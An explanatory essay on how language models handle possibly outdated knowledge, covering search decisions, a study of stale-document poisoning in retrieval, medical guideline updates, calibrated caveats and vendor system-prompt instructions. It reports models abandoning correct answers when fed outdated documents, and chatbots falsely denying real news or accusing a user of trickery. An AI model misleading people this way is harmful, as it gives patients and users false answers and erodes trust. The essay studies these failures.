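The instruction is less helpful for claims that sound timeless. Whether long-term antibiotics prevent urinary infections in children doesn't look like a question about current events, yet Cochrane's conclusion on it changed in 2019. A model that relied on the instruction's examples might answer from memory. Additional examples such as "what the evidence shows about a treatment" and "whether a problem is still unsolved" would help.

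Anthropic has also changed its guidance on how many searches to make. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared leaked prompts and found that Fable 5 was supposed to use one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1 is supposed to use as many as it needs to answer well, and no more. Breunig suggests that earlier versions may have followed the numbers too literally. The newer wording is closer to the rule above, which also applies to each further search. A second search adds little if a regulator's page has already settled the question, but it may help a lot if two sources disagree.

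OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published instructions this specific. CJR quotes OpenAI's marketing claim that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and adds that AI companies don't disclose how their systems make this choice. The website DEJAN posted a Gemini prompt, which Google has not published, stating that the model has no knowledge cutoff because it has access to search results. This instruction is risky because the weights still have a cutoff, and if a search fails or never runs, the model has less reason to treat what it learned in training as possibly outdated.

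### Outdated documents that override correct answers

A search can also make a correct answer wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each case, they prepared one document that supported the current answer and another, in the same format, that supported the old one. They asked models each question with no document and then with the outdated one, and calculated

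$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{answers right without the document but wrong with it}}{\text{all answers right without the document}}.$$

This leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

With the outdated document in the prompt and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine, and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.5, a stronger commercial model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they seem to have followed almost any document that told them what to do, whether or not it still applied.

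These figures don't mean that a third of searches spoil a correct answer. Each model read a single document that the researchers knew to be outdated, whereas a real search usually returns several pages, some of them current. But the risk is large enough to include in the rule. If $b$ is the chance that a search turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the wrong answer does the same harm as a stale one, a search is worthwhile only if

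$$P \times s \times H - (1 - P) \times b \times H > C.$$

For the patient's question, $P \times s$ is about 1%. Suppose one search in twenty returns only an outdated page that contradicts the model, and the model follows such a page 35% of the time. Then $b$ is about 1.8%, so the search does more harm than good on average. The risk is this high only for questions whose answer had already changed before the training cutoff, because old pages agree with the model if the answer has never changed.

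For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the document applied on one date but not on the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also included the date on which the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date, and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

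An end date nearly reveals the answer, as Gracia's labels did for corrected laws, but this result still suggests that a model should look for a newer edition or a notice of withdrawal before relying on a guideline. A publication date can't show whether a guideline still applies, since one from 2015 may be current and one from 2024 may have lapsed. Sorting the search results can also help a little. A program that favoured recent documents and looked for signs that one had replaced another cut the poisoning rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

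A model shouldn't assume that a retrieved page is newer than its own knowledge. If it remembers that the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, it shouldn't change its answer because of a legal guide from 2023. Developers should tell models to follow the newest reliable evidence, even when that evidence comes from training rather than a search.

### Recognising a revision without fully applying it

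A model given the right document may still use only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changes from pairs of guidelines, then rechecked each one and rejected 140. The changes include new recommendations, removals, different doses and different rules about which patients qualify.

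In the main test, each of 14 models read the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then wrote its own recommendation. GPT-5 graded every answer on three points:

- **Recognition:** the answer reflects the change.
- **Clinical correctness:** the recommendation is medically right under the updated guideline.
- **Full incorporation:** the answer includes everything in the revision that matters clinically.

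| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
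| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised nearly every revision but fully incorporated only about four in five. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed. It was 32.3 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 30.8 for the largest.

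Most of the incomplete answers contained no outdated guidance. Qwen3 4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new guidance. Common errors included leaving out a minor detail or an important condition, or giving the wrong strength for a recommendation. Models also did worse when the updated recommendation was longer, as one would expect if they were mainly leaving things out.

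Omissions can still matter to a patient. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged 144 to be incomplete and 62 to be clinically wrong, and 61 of the wrong answers were also incomplete. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds, so these proportions may not apply to the full set.

The clinicians judged 52% of the answers fully incorporated, while GPT-5 judged 57% of the same answers fully incorporated, so the true figures for all 14 models may be a little lower than those in the table. GPT-5 also built the dataset, so if it misread a guideline, the error could affect both the dataset and the grading. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3 4B's answers, the difference between recognition and full incorporation was 31.4 points, almost the same as before.

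Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3 4B to give the updated evidence priority over conflicting or outdated guidance. The share of answers that fully incorporated the evidence rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance. But answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose by 2.4 points. The prompt did little to reduce omissions, but it reduced the errors that matter most for overturned claims. It is easy to add, though the researchers tried it on only one small model.

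This seems to conflict with the results of Ahmed and colleagues, where an instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the errors. The difference is that ChronoEvo always provided the current guideline. A similar instruction helps when the document is current but does harm when it is outdated, so a model needs to establish whether a document is current before deciding how far to follow it. ChronoEvo also doesn't test whether models can find the right guideline, so results after a real search are likely to be worse.

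### Why a mixture can be worse than a stale answer

Suppose an old guideline recommended 10 mg of a drug twice a day, and a new one recommends 20 mg once a day. A model that combines the new dose with the old schedule would recommend 20 mg twice a day, which is double the daily total in either guideline. Repeating the old guideline in full would have given the patient the same daily total as the new one. This example is invented, but 152 of the changes in ChronoEvo concern doses or schedules.

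Outdated claims are also harder to notice when an answer mixes them with newer ones. A doctor who reads that a 2024 guideline recommends sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer can see the year and look for a later edition. If the doctor instead reads that the 2025 edition recommends both that drug and trastuzumab deruxtecan, the new drug makes the answer look up to date, and the doctor may have less reason to check the rest.

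Since no edition ever contained the combined advice, the answer is fabricated rather than stale, and adding a date wouldn't fix it.

Mixing old and new information isn't always dangerous. If two recommendations are independent, updating one is better than updating neither. When the parts depend on each other, as doses and schedules do, a model should take the whole recommendation from the new source, including who qualifies and any exceptions. Editing the remembered answer instead makes it easier to leave an old detail in place. No one seems to have tested whether taking the whole recommendation from the new source reduces mixtures, but ChronoEvo could be used to find out.

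### Denying true news

Models also make the opposite mistake of rejecting newer information because it conflicts with their training data. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model rejected the year when he told it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once the model could look up the date, it accepted the correct year and apologised.

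Gemini 3 didn't need to rely much on Karpathy's word to get the year right. There is usually a gap between the end of a model's training data and its use, so a model with data through 2024 should expect the year to be at least 2025, even if the prompt doesn't give the date.

The mistake can also affect ordinary work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent AI events. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". The model could have edited the text without deciding whether the events were real.

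A more serious case came on January 3, 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked the free, default versions of several chatbots about it, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

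WIRED blamed the errors on the models' training cutoffs, including a September 2024 cutoff for that version of ChatGPT. CJR disagrees. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. More articles were available by then, but the other chatbots had answered correctly on January 3, which suggests that there was already enough to find. More likely, ChatGPT didn't search, or didn't search properly, the first time. A Perplexity spokesperson said its chatbot made its error because the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used fewer resources on it.

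ChatGPT lacked the news because it didn't search, but that doesn't explain why it denied it. It had no text from the previous 15 months, so it had no basis for saying that the capture hadn't happened. It could have said that it had no information about the capture.

The problem may persist even when a user supplies evidence. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) describes ChatGPT denying that US forces had captured Maduro and that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, despite the material the blogger had provided. ChatGPT corrected itself in May. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the other cases.

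A model may be more likely to deny true news when the news resembles a falsehood covered in its training data. Willison reports that Anthropic once had to tell Claude who had won the 2024 US presidential election. Claude had been trained on data that covered Donald Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, and would otherwise deny that he was president. Anthropic stopped including the election result after a later model's training data covered the new presidency.

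Developers can also add notices about other events, such as the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to confirm the suspension and to check for later developments if it can search. But developers can write such notices for only a few events, and only after they happen, so a model also needs a general way to handle news it can't have learned in training.

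Simply believing users would create a different problem. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models repeated misinformation.

### Weighing a user's report of a later event

If a model can search, it should usually check a surprising report before answering. If it can't, it can estimate how likely the report is to be true. Let $P_0$ be the chance that the event happened during the gap, before taking the user's report into account. Let $k$ be how many times more likely a user is to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance $p$ that the report is true is given by

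$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k \times \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}.$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the type of report matters.

| Report | Chance before the report, $P_0$ | $k$ | Chance after the report, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A governor has left office | 30% | 100 | 98% |
| A foreign army has captured a president | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| A famous actor has died suddenly | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| An engineer has built a perpetual-motion machine | 0.001% | 100 | 0.1% |

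The capture of a president is unlikely in any given year, but people seldom mention such a specific event unless they have seen it reported. A single sentence from a user can therefore raise its probability from 1% to about 50%. The actor's death also starts at 1% but ends up far less likely than the capture, because $k$ is small for the kinds of story that people often make up. The perpetual-motion machine stays very unlikely because it would contradict well-established physics, not just old news reports.

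A longer gap after the training cutoff leaves more time for the event to happen. If the chance of a capture is 1% over 15 months, it is only about 0.13% over two months, and the same report would raise that 0.13% to about 12%. If the user says that a major event took place well before the cutoff, the model's lack of memory of it is evidence against the report. That evidence is weaker for the last months before the cutoff, because the training data covers them less fully.

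What the model should do also depends on the harm from each mistake. If $A$ is the harm of acting on a false report and $R$ is the harm of ignoring a true one, the model should act on the report when

$$p > \frac{A}{A + R}.$$

Suppose a patient tells a model without web access that the manufacturer has recalled their medicine. Suggesting a call to the pharmacist before the next dose does little harm if the report is false, but ignoring a true report could leave the patient taking a harmful drug. If ignoring a true report would be nine times as harmful as acting on a false one, the model should suggest the call when the chance of a recall is above 10%. Now suppose the patient says that regulators have doubled the maximum dose. Acting on a false report could cause an overdose, while ignoring a true one would probably only delay a change in treatment. If acting on a false report would be nine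 times as harmful as ignoring a true one, the threshold rises to 90%. If each report has a 50% chance of being true, the model should suggest calling the pharmacist about the recall but should not rely on the higher dose.

This is compatible with Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it can't verify without a search. The model can tell the patient that it doesn't know whether there has been a recall and still recommend the call. It can also help a user plan around a new law by assuming the user has described it correctly, as long as it makes clear that the plan depends on that assumption. A pasted article or an official notice normally deserves more weight than an unsupported statement, though people can fake those too.

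## Wording the answer so that warnings stay informative

A model that can't search can either state a possibly outdated claim plainly or flag it, and the best choice depends on the claim.

### Five ways to word the same two claims

Suppose a model has a June 2026 training cutoff and no web access. In December 2026, someone asks it whether P versus NP has been solved, and then when the Battle of Hastings took place. The table shows how the model could answer.

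| Choice | Open question | Stable fact |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | "P versus NP is unsolved." | "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066." |
| General disclaimer | "P versus NP is unsolved. My information may be out of date." | "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. My information may be out of date." |
| Date the claim | "As of June 2026, P versus NP was unsolved." | "As of June 2026, the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066." |
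| Flag only claims likely to have changed | "P versus NP was unsolved when my training data ended, but that may have changed." | "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066." |
| Name the event that would change the answer | "P versus NP is unsolved, unless someone has settled it since June 2026 with a proof either way." | "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, unless historians have since found evidence for another year." |

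Leaving out a warning keeps the answer short and is usually right, because only about 2 to 5% of answers to general factual questions go out of date over 13 months. For a question about the Battle of Hastings, every other choice either adds a pointless remark or produces the same answer.

A general disclaimer covers every claim without requiring any judgement from the model. It applies even to a finding that a journal retracted after the training cutoff, which the model has no particular reason to doubt. It distracts readers very little if it appears once, for example as a notice in the chat window. If it follows every answer, it casts doubt even on claims that are unlikely to have been overturned, such as the date of a medieval battle.

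Dating a claim keeps it true whatever happens later and lets the reader judge how much to rely on it, so the model doesn't need to estimate the risk that the claim has been overturned. The model needs a date it can vouch for, and the training cutoff is often the wrong one. A model with a 2023 cutoff might write that "as of 2023" there was too little evidence on long-term antibiotics for children's urinary infections. That would be false, because Cochrane's reviewers had changed their verdict in 2019. "In 2011, Cochrane's reviewers found too little evidence" is true and shows the reader how old the information is. The cutoff is a safe date only when the model could hardly have missed news that overturned the claim, such as an accepted proof about P versus NP.

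Flagging only the claims that are likely to have changed makes each flag worth reading, as long as the model can tell which claims those are. Naming an event that could overturn the claim is even more useful, because it gives the reader something to look for. A patient who reads that a drug's approval depends on a confirmatory trial can ask a doctor about that trial, whereas "this may be out of date" gives the patient nothing specific to ask about. The model has to know what could change the answer, though, and it should avoid hinting at the outcome. For example, "unless someone has proved that P and NP are different" leaves out the possibility that someone has proved them equal.

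A reasonable default is for a model to add nothing to stable facts and, for claims that may well have changed, to give a date and name the event that would overturn them: "P versus NP was unsolved as of June 2026. I can't search, so check whether anyone has published an accepted proof since." The second sentence is useful even if the problem is still open.

### How much a flag changes the risk

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are stale, so a given answer has a 10% chance of being stale. If the model flags all 1,000, a flagged answer still has a 10% chance of being stale, and the flags don't help the reader decide which answers to doubt.

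Now suppose the model flags 80 of the stale answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones. There are 170 flags, so

$$P(\text{stale} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{80}{170} \approx 47\%, \qquad P(\text{stale} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{20}{830} \approx 2.4\%.$$

| Policy | Flags | Risk with a flag | Risk without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | – | 10% |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Flag a random half | 500 | 10% | 10% |
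| Flag 80 stale and 90 sound answers | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |

A reader who has time to look up only 170 of the answers would find about 17 stale ones if the model had flagged every answer, and 80 if it had flagged selectively.

How informative a flag is depends on the ratio of the share of stale answers flagged to the share of sound answers flagged. Here the shares are 80% and 10%, so the ratio is 8. By Bayes' theorem, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is stale by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and a flag leaves the odds unchanged, however many answers are flagged.

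Real models can come close to that. In Zhang and Choi's 2023 test, GPT-4 hedged or declined to answer on 79% of the questions whose answers hadn't changed between 2018 and 2021 and, judging by its overall rate, on about 93% of those whose answers had. It therefore flagged changed answers only about 1.2 times as often as unchanged ones. If those earlier changes are a fair guide to later ones, a flag from GPT-4 raised the probability of a changed answer from 49% to about 53%, while the absence of a flag lowered it to about 23%. The absence of a flag was more informative, but GPT-4 left the flag off only one answer in seven.

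### When a flag is worth adding

Let $p$ be the chance that a claim has been overturned, $H$ the harm that a flag would prevent if it has, and $N$ the cost of a needless flag. If the model adds a flag, the expected cost is $(1-p)N$, because the flag is needless whenever the claim still holds. If it leaves the flag off, the expected cost is $pH$. Flagging is better when

$$(1-p)N < pH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{N}{N+H}.$$

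The table applies this to four cases. The costs are invented, and the first two probabilities are the earlier estimates for 13 months.

| Case | $p$ | $H$ | $N$ | Threshold | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks the date of the Battle of Hastings | Close to 0 | $1 | 5 cents | 4.8% | No |
| A student asks whether P versus NP is solved | 5% | $1 | 5 cents | 4.8% | Barely |
| A patient asks about a treatment for which a review found too little evidence | 2% | $1,000 | $1 | 0.1% | Yes |
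| A patient asks about a treatment they take, which a review supported | 2% | $1,000 | $100 | 9.1% | No |

In the last case, a needless flag is expensive because it might lead the patient to stop an effective treatment. The model can reduce that cost by rewording the flag. If it writes "Keep taking it for now, and ask your doctor whether the advice has changed since 2025", a needless flag might cost only $10. The threshold would fall to 1%, and the flag would be worth adding.

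Following the rule can also mean flagging every answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, flagging everything does $900N$ of harm, while the selective policy does $90N + 20H$ because it adds 90 needless flags and misses 20 stale answers. The two are equal when $H = 40.5N$. If an unflagged stale answer is more than about 40 times as harmful as a needless flag, flagging everything does less harm, even though it doesn't help the reader tell the answers apart. This agrees with the threshold, since $N/(N + 40.5N)$ is 2.4%, the risk that an unflagged answer is stale under the selective policy.

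That conclusion depends on readers taking every flag seriously, no matter how many they see. Suppose $H = 100N$. The total is then $900N$ for flagging everything and $2{,}090N$ for flagging selectively. But if readers ignored 12% of the flags when every answer had one, and heeded all of them when flagging was selective, the harm from the stale answers whose flags they ignored would raise the first total to $2{,}100N$, slightly above the second.

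Research on medical software suggests that people ignore far more than 12% of frequent warnings. Hospital systems warn doctors when a prescription might be unsafe, for instance because two drugs interact. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of these systems and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96% of the alerts. Many of those decisions were sensible, because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day is likely to dismiss an important one eventually. If a chatbot ends each answer with the same caveat, users are likely to ignore it in the same way.

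### Anthropic's instructions on the cutoff

Anthropic publishes instructions for Claude that address this choice. For current models, Anthropic says it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, where Claude can't check a claim.

The July 2024 system prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 3* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2023 and tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual" from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. It also lets Claude mention this when relevant.

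This is a good standard, because most people already know how to apply it. Someone who came back in December after six months without news would give the date of the Battle of Hastings with no caveat. They might say that P versus NP was open when they left. They would be even more careful about who had won an election in November. The instruction doesn't list risky topics, so the model has to imagine the conversation correctly. That may be a lot to ask, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that models that can repeat the current date don't always apply it.

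The same prompt has a more explicit rule for fabrication. If an answer contains precise details that probably appear only once or twice on the internet, Claude should end with a reminder that it may hallucinate. Claude should leave the reminder out when the information probably appears many times, which keeps the reminder rare. This rule wouldn't work for stale answers, though, since thousands of pages may repeat an overturned claim.

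Later versions added more instructions about outdated knowledge:

| Version | Cutoff in the prompt | Instruction on possibly outdated knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | August 2023 | Answer as an informed person from that month would |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | April 2024 | Never imply that later events are rumours; no need to repeat the cutoff |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May 2025 | For current news, give the latest known information, add that things may have changed, and suggest web search |
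| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | August 2025 | Also do this wherever later developments could have superseded Claude's knowledge |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | June 2026 | Also mention when Claude can't verify a specific figure, name or fact |
| Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | May 2026 | As for Sonnet 4.6, in shorter form |

The system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as copied in PromptHub's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet SP*, instructed Claude to warn users that references might be invented whenever it cited an article, paper or book. This blanket warning made more sense when models often invented references and couldn't look them up.

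In the November 2025 prompt, Anthropic limited the warning about outdated knowledge mainly to current news and events, with elected officials as the example. By February 17, 2026, it had extended the warning to any question where Claude's knowledge "could be superseded or incomplete" because of later developments. The extension covers claims that don't look like news, such as the status of an open problem or the conclusion of a medical review.

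Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) includes an earlier text and a newer, shorter one from November 9, 2026. The newer text tells Claude to add a warning and suggest a web search whenever its knowledge "could be superseded", but to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same two instructions, also dated November 9, plus one to keep caveats brief.

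These instructions are in tension. Almost any claim could be superseded, even the date of a battle, so taking the instructions literally would mean flagging nearly every answer. Flagging a claim whenever $p$ is above zero makes sense only if needless flags do no harm. The instruction about relevance suggests that Anthropic thinks they do some harm, but strictly it covers only mentions of the cutoff. Claude could obey both instructions by adding "this may be out of date" to everything and never giving its cutoff date, but that would be the least useful combination for a reader.

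A more sensible reading is that "could be superseded" refers to the kinds of answers that change over time. Suppose, as in the earlier estimates, that 15% of answers are of this kind and 21% of those change within 13 months. Out of 1,000 answers, Claude would then flag 150, of which about 32 would be stale. A flagged answer would have a 21% chance of being stale, and an unflagged one almost none. If Claude instead read "could" literally, it would flag all 1,000 answers, and a flagged answer would have only a 3% chance of being stale.

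The September text for Fable 5.1 has a similar problem. Anthropic wants Claude to say so when it gives a web address, ID, figure, name or fact that it can't verify. Without a search tool, Claude can't verify any fact against an outside source, so a literal reading would again require a warning about the Battle of Hastings. Most items in the list are details that models tend to invent, which suggests that Anthropic wrote the line to prevent fabrication. The November text for Opus 5 omits this line, but that could be because the two models have different weaknesses, so it isn't good evidence that Anthropic changed its mind.

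Anthropic could resolve the tension by adding the other half of the rule, as it did for obscure topics in 2024. The instruction could read, "If an answer is of a kind that changes, and may well have changed since June 2026, Claude gives the date of its information and names what would change it. Claude adds no such note to settled facts." This would be about as long as the current instructions.

### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

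OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec states how OpenAI intends its models to behave, whereas Anthropic's prompt is text that Claude reads at the start of a chat.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a general principle, "Express uncertainty". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists it as a guideline, the kind of default that users and developers can override most easily. "Do not lie" is a user-level rule, which is harder to override. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can therefore ask for answers without hedging, as long as the model doesn't lie.

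That edition also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking reflects both harms in the threshold formula. Hedging lowers the rank of a right answer, so a needless flag does some harm, and it raises the rank of a wrong answer, so a flag on a stale answer prevents some. The ranking doesn't show how large either harm is, but the edition adds a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. By that test, a model should flag a claim about a drug's approval when answering a patient, but never one about the Battle of Hastings.

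The ranking fits outdated claims less well in one respect, because it places declining to answer above giving a hedged wrong answer. "As of September 2022, the governor of Pennsylvania was Tom Wolf" is true, and it gives a reader in 2026 a name and a date to start from, which is more helpful than a refusal. A model that treated every possibly outdated answer as possibly wrong would withhold a lot of useful information.

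OpenAI updated its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Both topics are relevant when a model is given information about an event after its cutoff.

Anthropic's instructions are more specific about time, since they give Claude a cutoff date and tell it to suggest a web search. OpenAI's principle better explains when a warning is worth including. A developer could easily use both.

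### How readers respond to expressed doubt

The arithmetic depends on readers trusting flagged answers less and unflagged answers more. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review written before chatbots were common, argued that information about uncertainty can help people decide when to trust a model if it is well calibrated and communicated effectively. Researchers have since tested expressions of doubt in experiments with chatbot users.

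Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with access to responses from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the responses expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in the system and agreed with its answers less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

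This is some evidence for writing "My information ends in June 2026" instead of "Information may be outdated", but it isn't strong, because a significant effect for one wording and a non-significant effect for the other don't establish that their effects differ.

Too much doubt can also reduce performance. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best results in the game. However, each of the study's six groups had only about 26 people, and a word game has little in common with a question about a drug. Microsoft similarly advises designers to match the certainty of the wording to how well the system performs, and lists both overly certain and overly uncertain language as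 pitfalls.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) report that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

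Readers seem to use differences in wording when those differences mean something. For a claim that may be outdated, the wording needs to match the estimated chance that it has been overturned, because the model's own confidence doesn't reflect changes since training.

None of these three experiments tested warnings about an answer's age. They varied doubt about whether an answer was right, and readers may react differently to "as of June 2026". A date sounds like a fact about the source, so people might trust the answer just as much and overlook the warning. They might also find a date easier to act on, since they would know which period to search. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same mixture of outdated and current answers in each of the five wordings, then counting how often they looked up each kind. The best wording would produce the largest difference between the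 two counts.

### Whether doubt spreads to other claims

A flag on one claim might make readers doubt the claims around it, or trust them too much. The closest evidence comes from experiments with warnings on news headlines, which suggest that general and specific warnings affect readers differently.

Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in false headlines, but also in true ones. Tags on particular headlines, such as "Rated false", lowered belief in those headlines and had no detectable effect on the others. If chatbot users react in the same way, a general disclaimer will make some of them doubt correct answers, while a flag on one sentence will mostly affect belief in that sentence.

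Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a different side effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When only some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a comparison group that saw no warnings. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong.

The two studies disagree about whether specific tags affect unlabelled headlines. Pennycook and colleagues had more than 5,000 people in their first experiment, so they could detect a small effect that a smaller study might miss. A chatbot's claims all come from the same source, so readers have more reason to generalise from one to the next than they do with headlines.

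Readers are partly justified in trusting unflagged answers more, because in the example with 1,000 answers, the absence of a flag lowers the risk that an answer is stale from 10% to 2.4%. But the 20 stale answers that the model missed now look safer too. Many of these will be claims that seemed settled, such as findings from a paper that a journal has since retracted. So even with selective flags, readers still need to check important claims, whether or not they have a flag.

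Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to mark some true headlines as verified. The extra trust in unlabeled headlines then disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could no longer assume that those headlines had been checked. A chatbot with a search tool could similarly tell the reader which claims it looked up and which it recalled without checking: "The FDA's website lists the drug as approved for breast cancer as of today. The response rate is from memory."

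If doubt about one claim does spread to others in the same answer, the position of the warning matters too. Suppose a model's answer includes two claims about sacituzumab govitecan from early 2024: the response rate in its first trial and its approval for urothelial cancer. A warning at the end of the paragraph would seem to cover both, although only the approval can lapse. The model could instead put the date and the event that might change the approval next to that claim: "In the first trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients. The FDA had approved the drug for this cancer as of early 2024, but the approval depended on a later trial, so it's worth checking whether it still stands."

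## Training and testing a model on changed and unchanged facts

Developers can train a model to handle outdated claims better instead of relying on instructions. To find out whether the training worked, they need a test that counts stale answers and needless flags separately, which the best-known benchmarks on models and time don't do.

### What the general benchmarks measure

The earliest benchmarks on changing facts tested whether a model knew the right answer for a particular date. In TempLAMA (2022), the model fills in blanks in statements about a given year, such as the team an athlete played for. StreamingQA, from the same year, has 36,800 questions based on dated news stories. FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs*, has questions about the present, such as who won the most recent Super Bowl. Its graders checked whether answers were correct and whether they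 contained hallucinations.

| Model | FreshQA without search | FreshQA with search | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 74.0% | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6% | 75.2% | 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 75.6% | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9% | 79.6% | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 75.5% | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.7% | 49 |

The first three rows come from *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026). The last three come from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which kept only questions about fast-changing facts. The two halves of the table therefore aren't comparable. Each question in the lower half counts for two percentage points.

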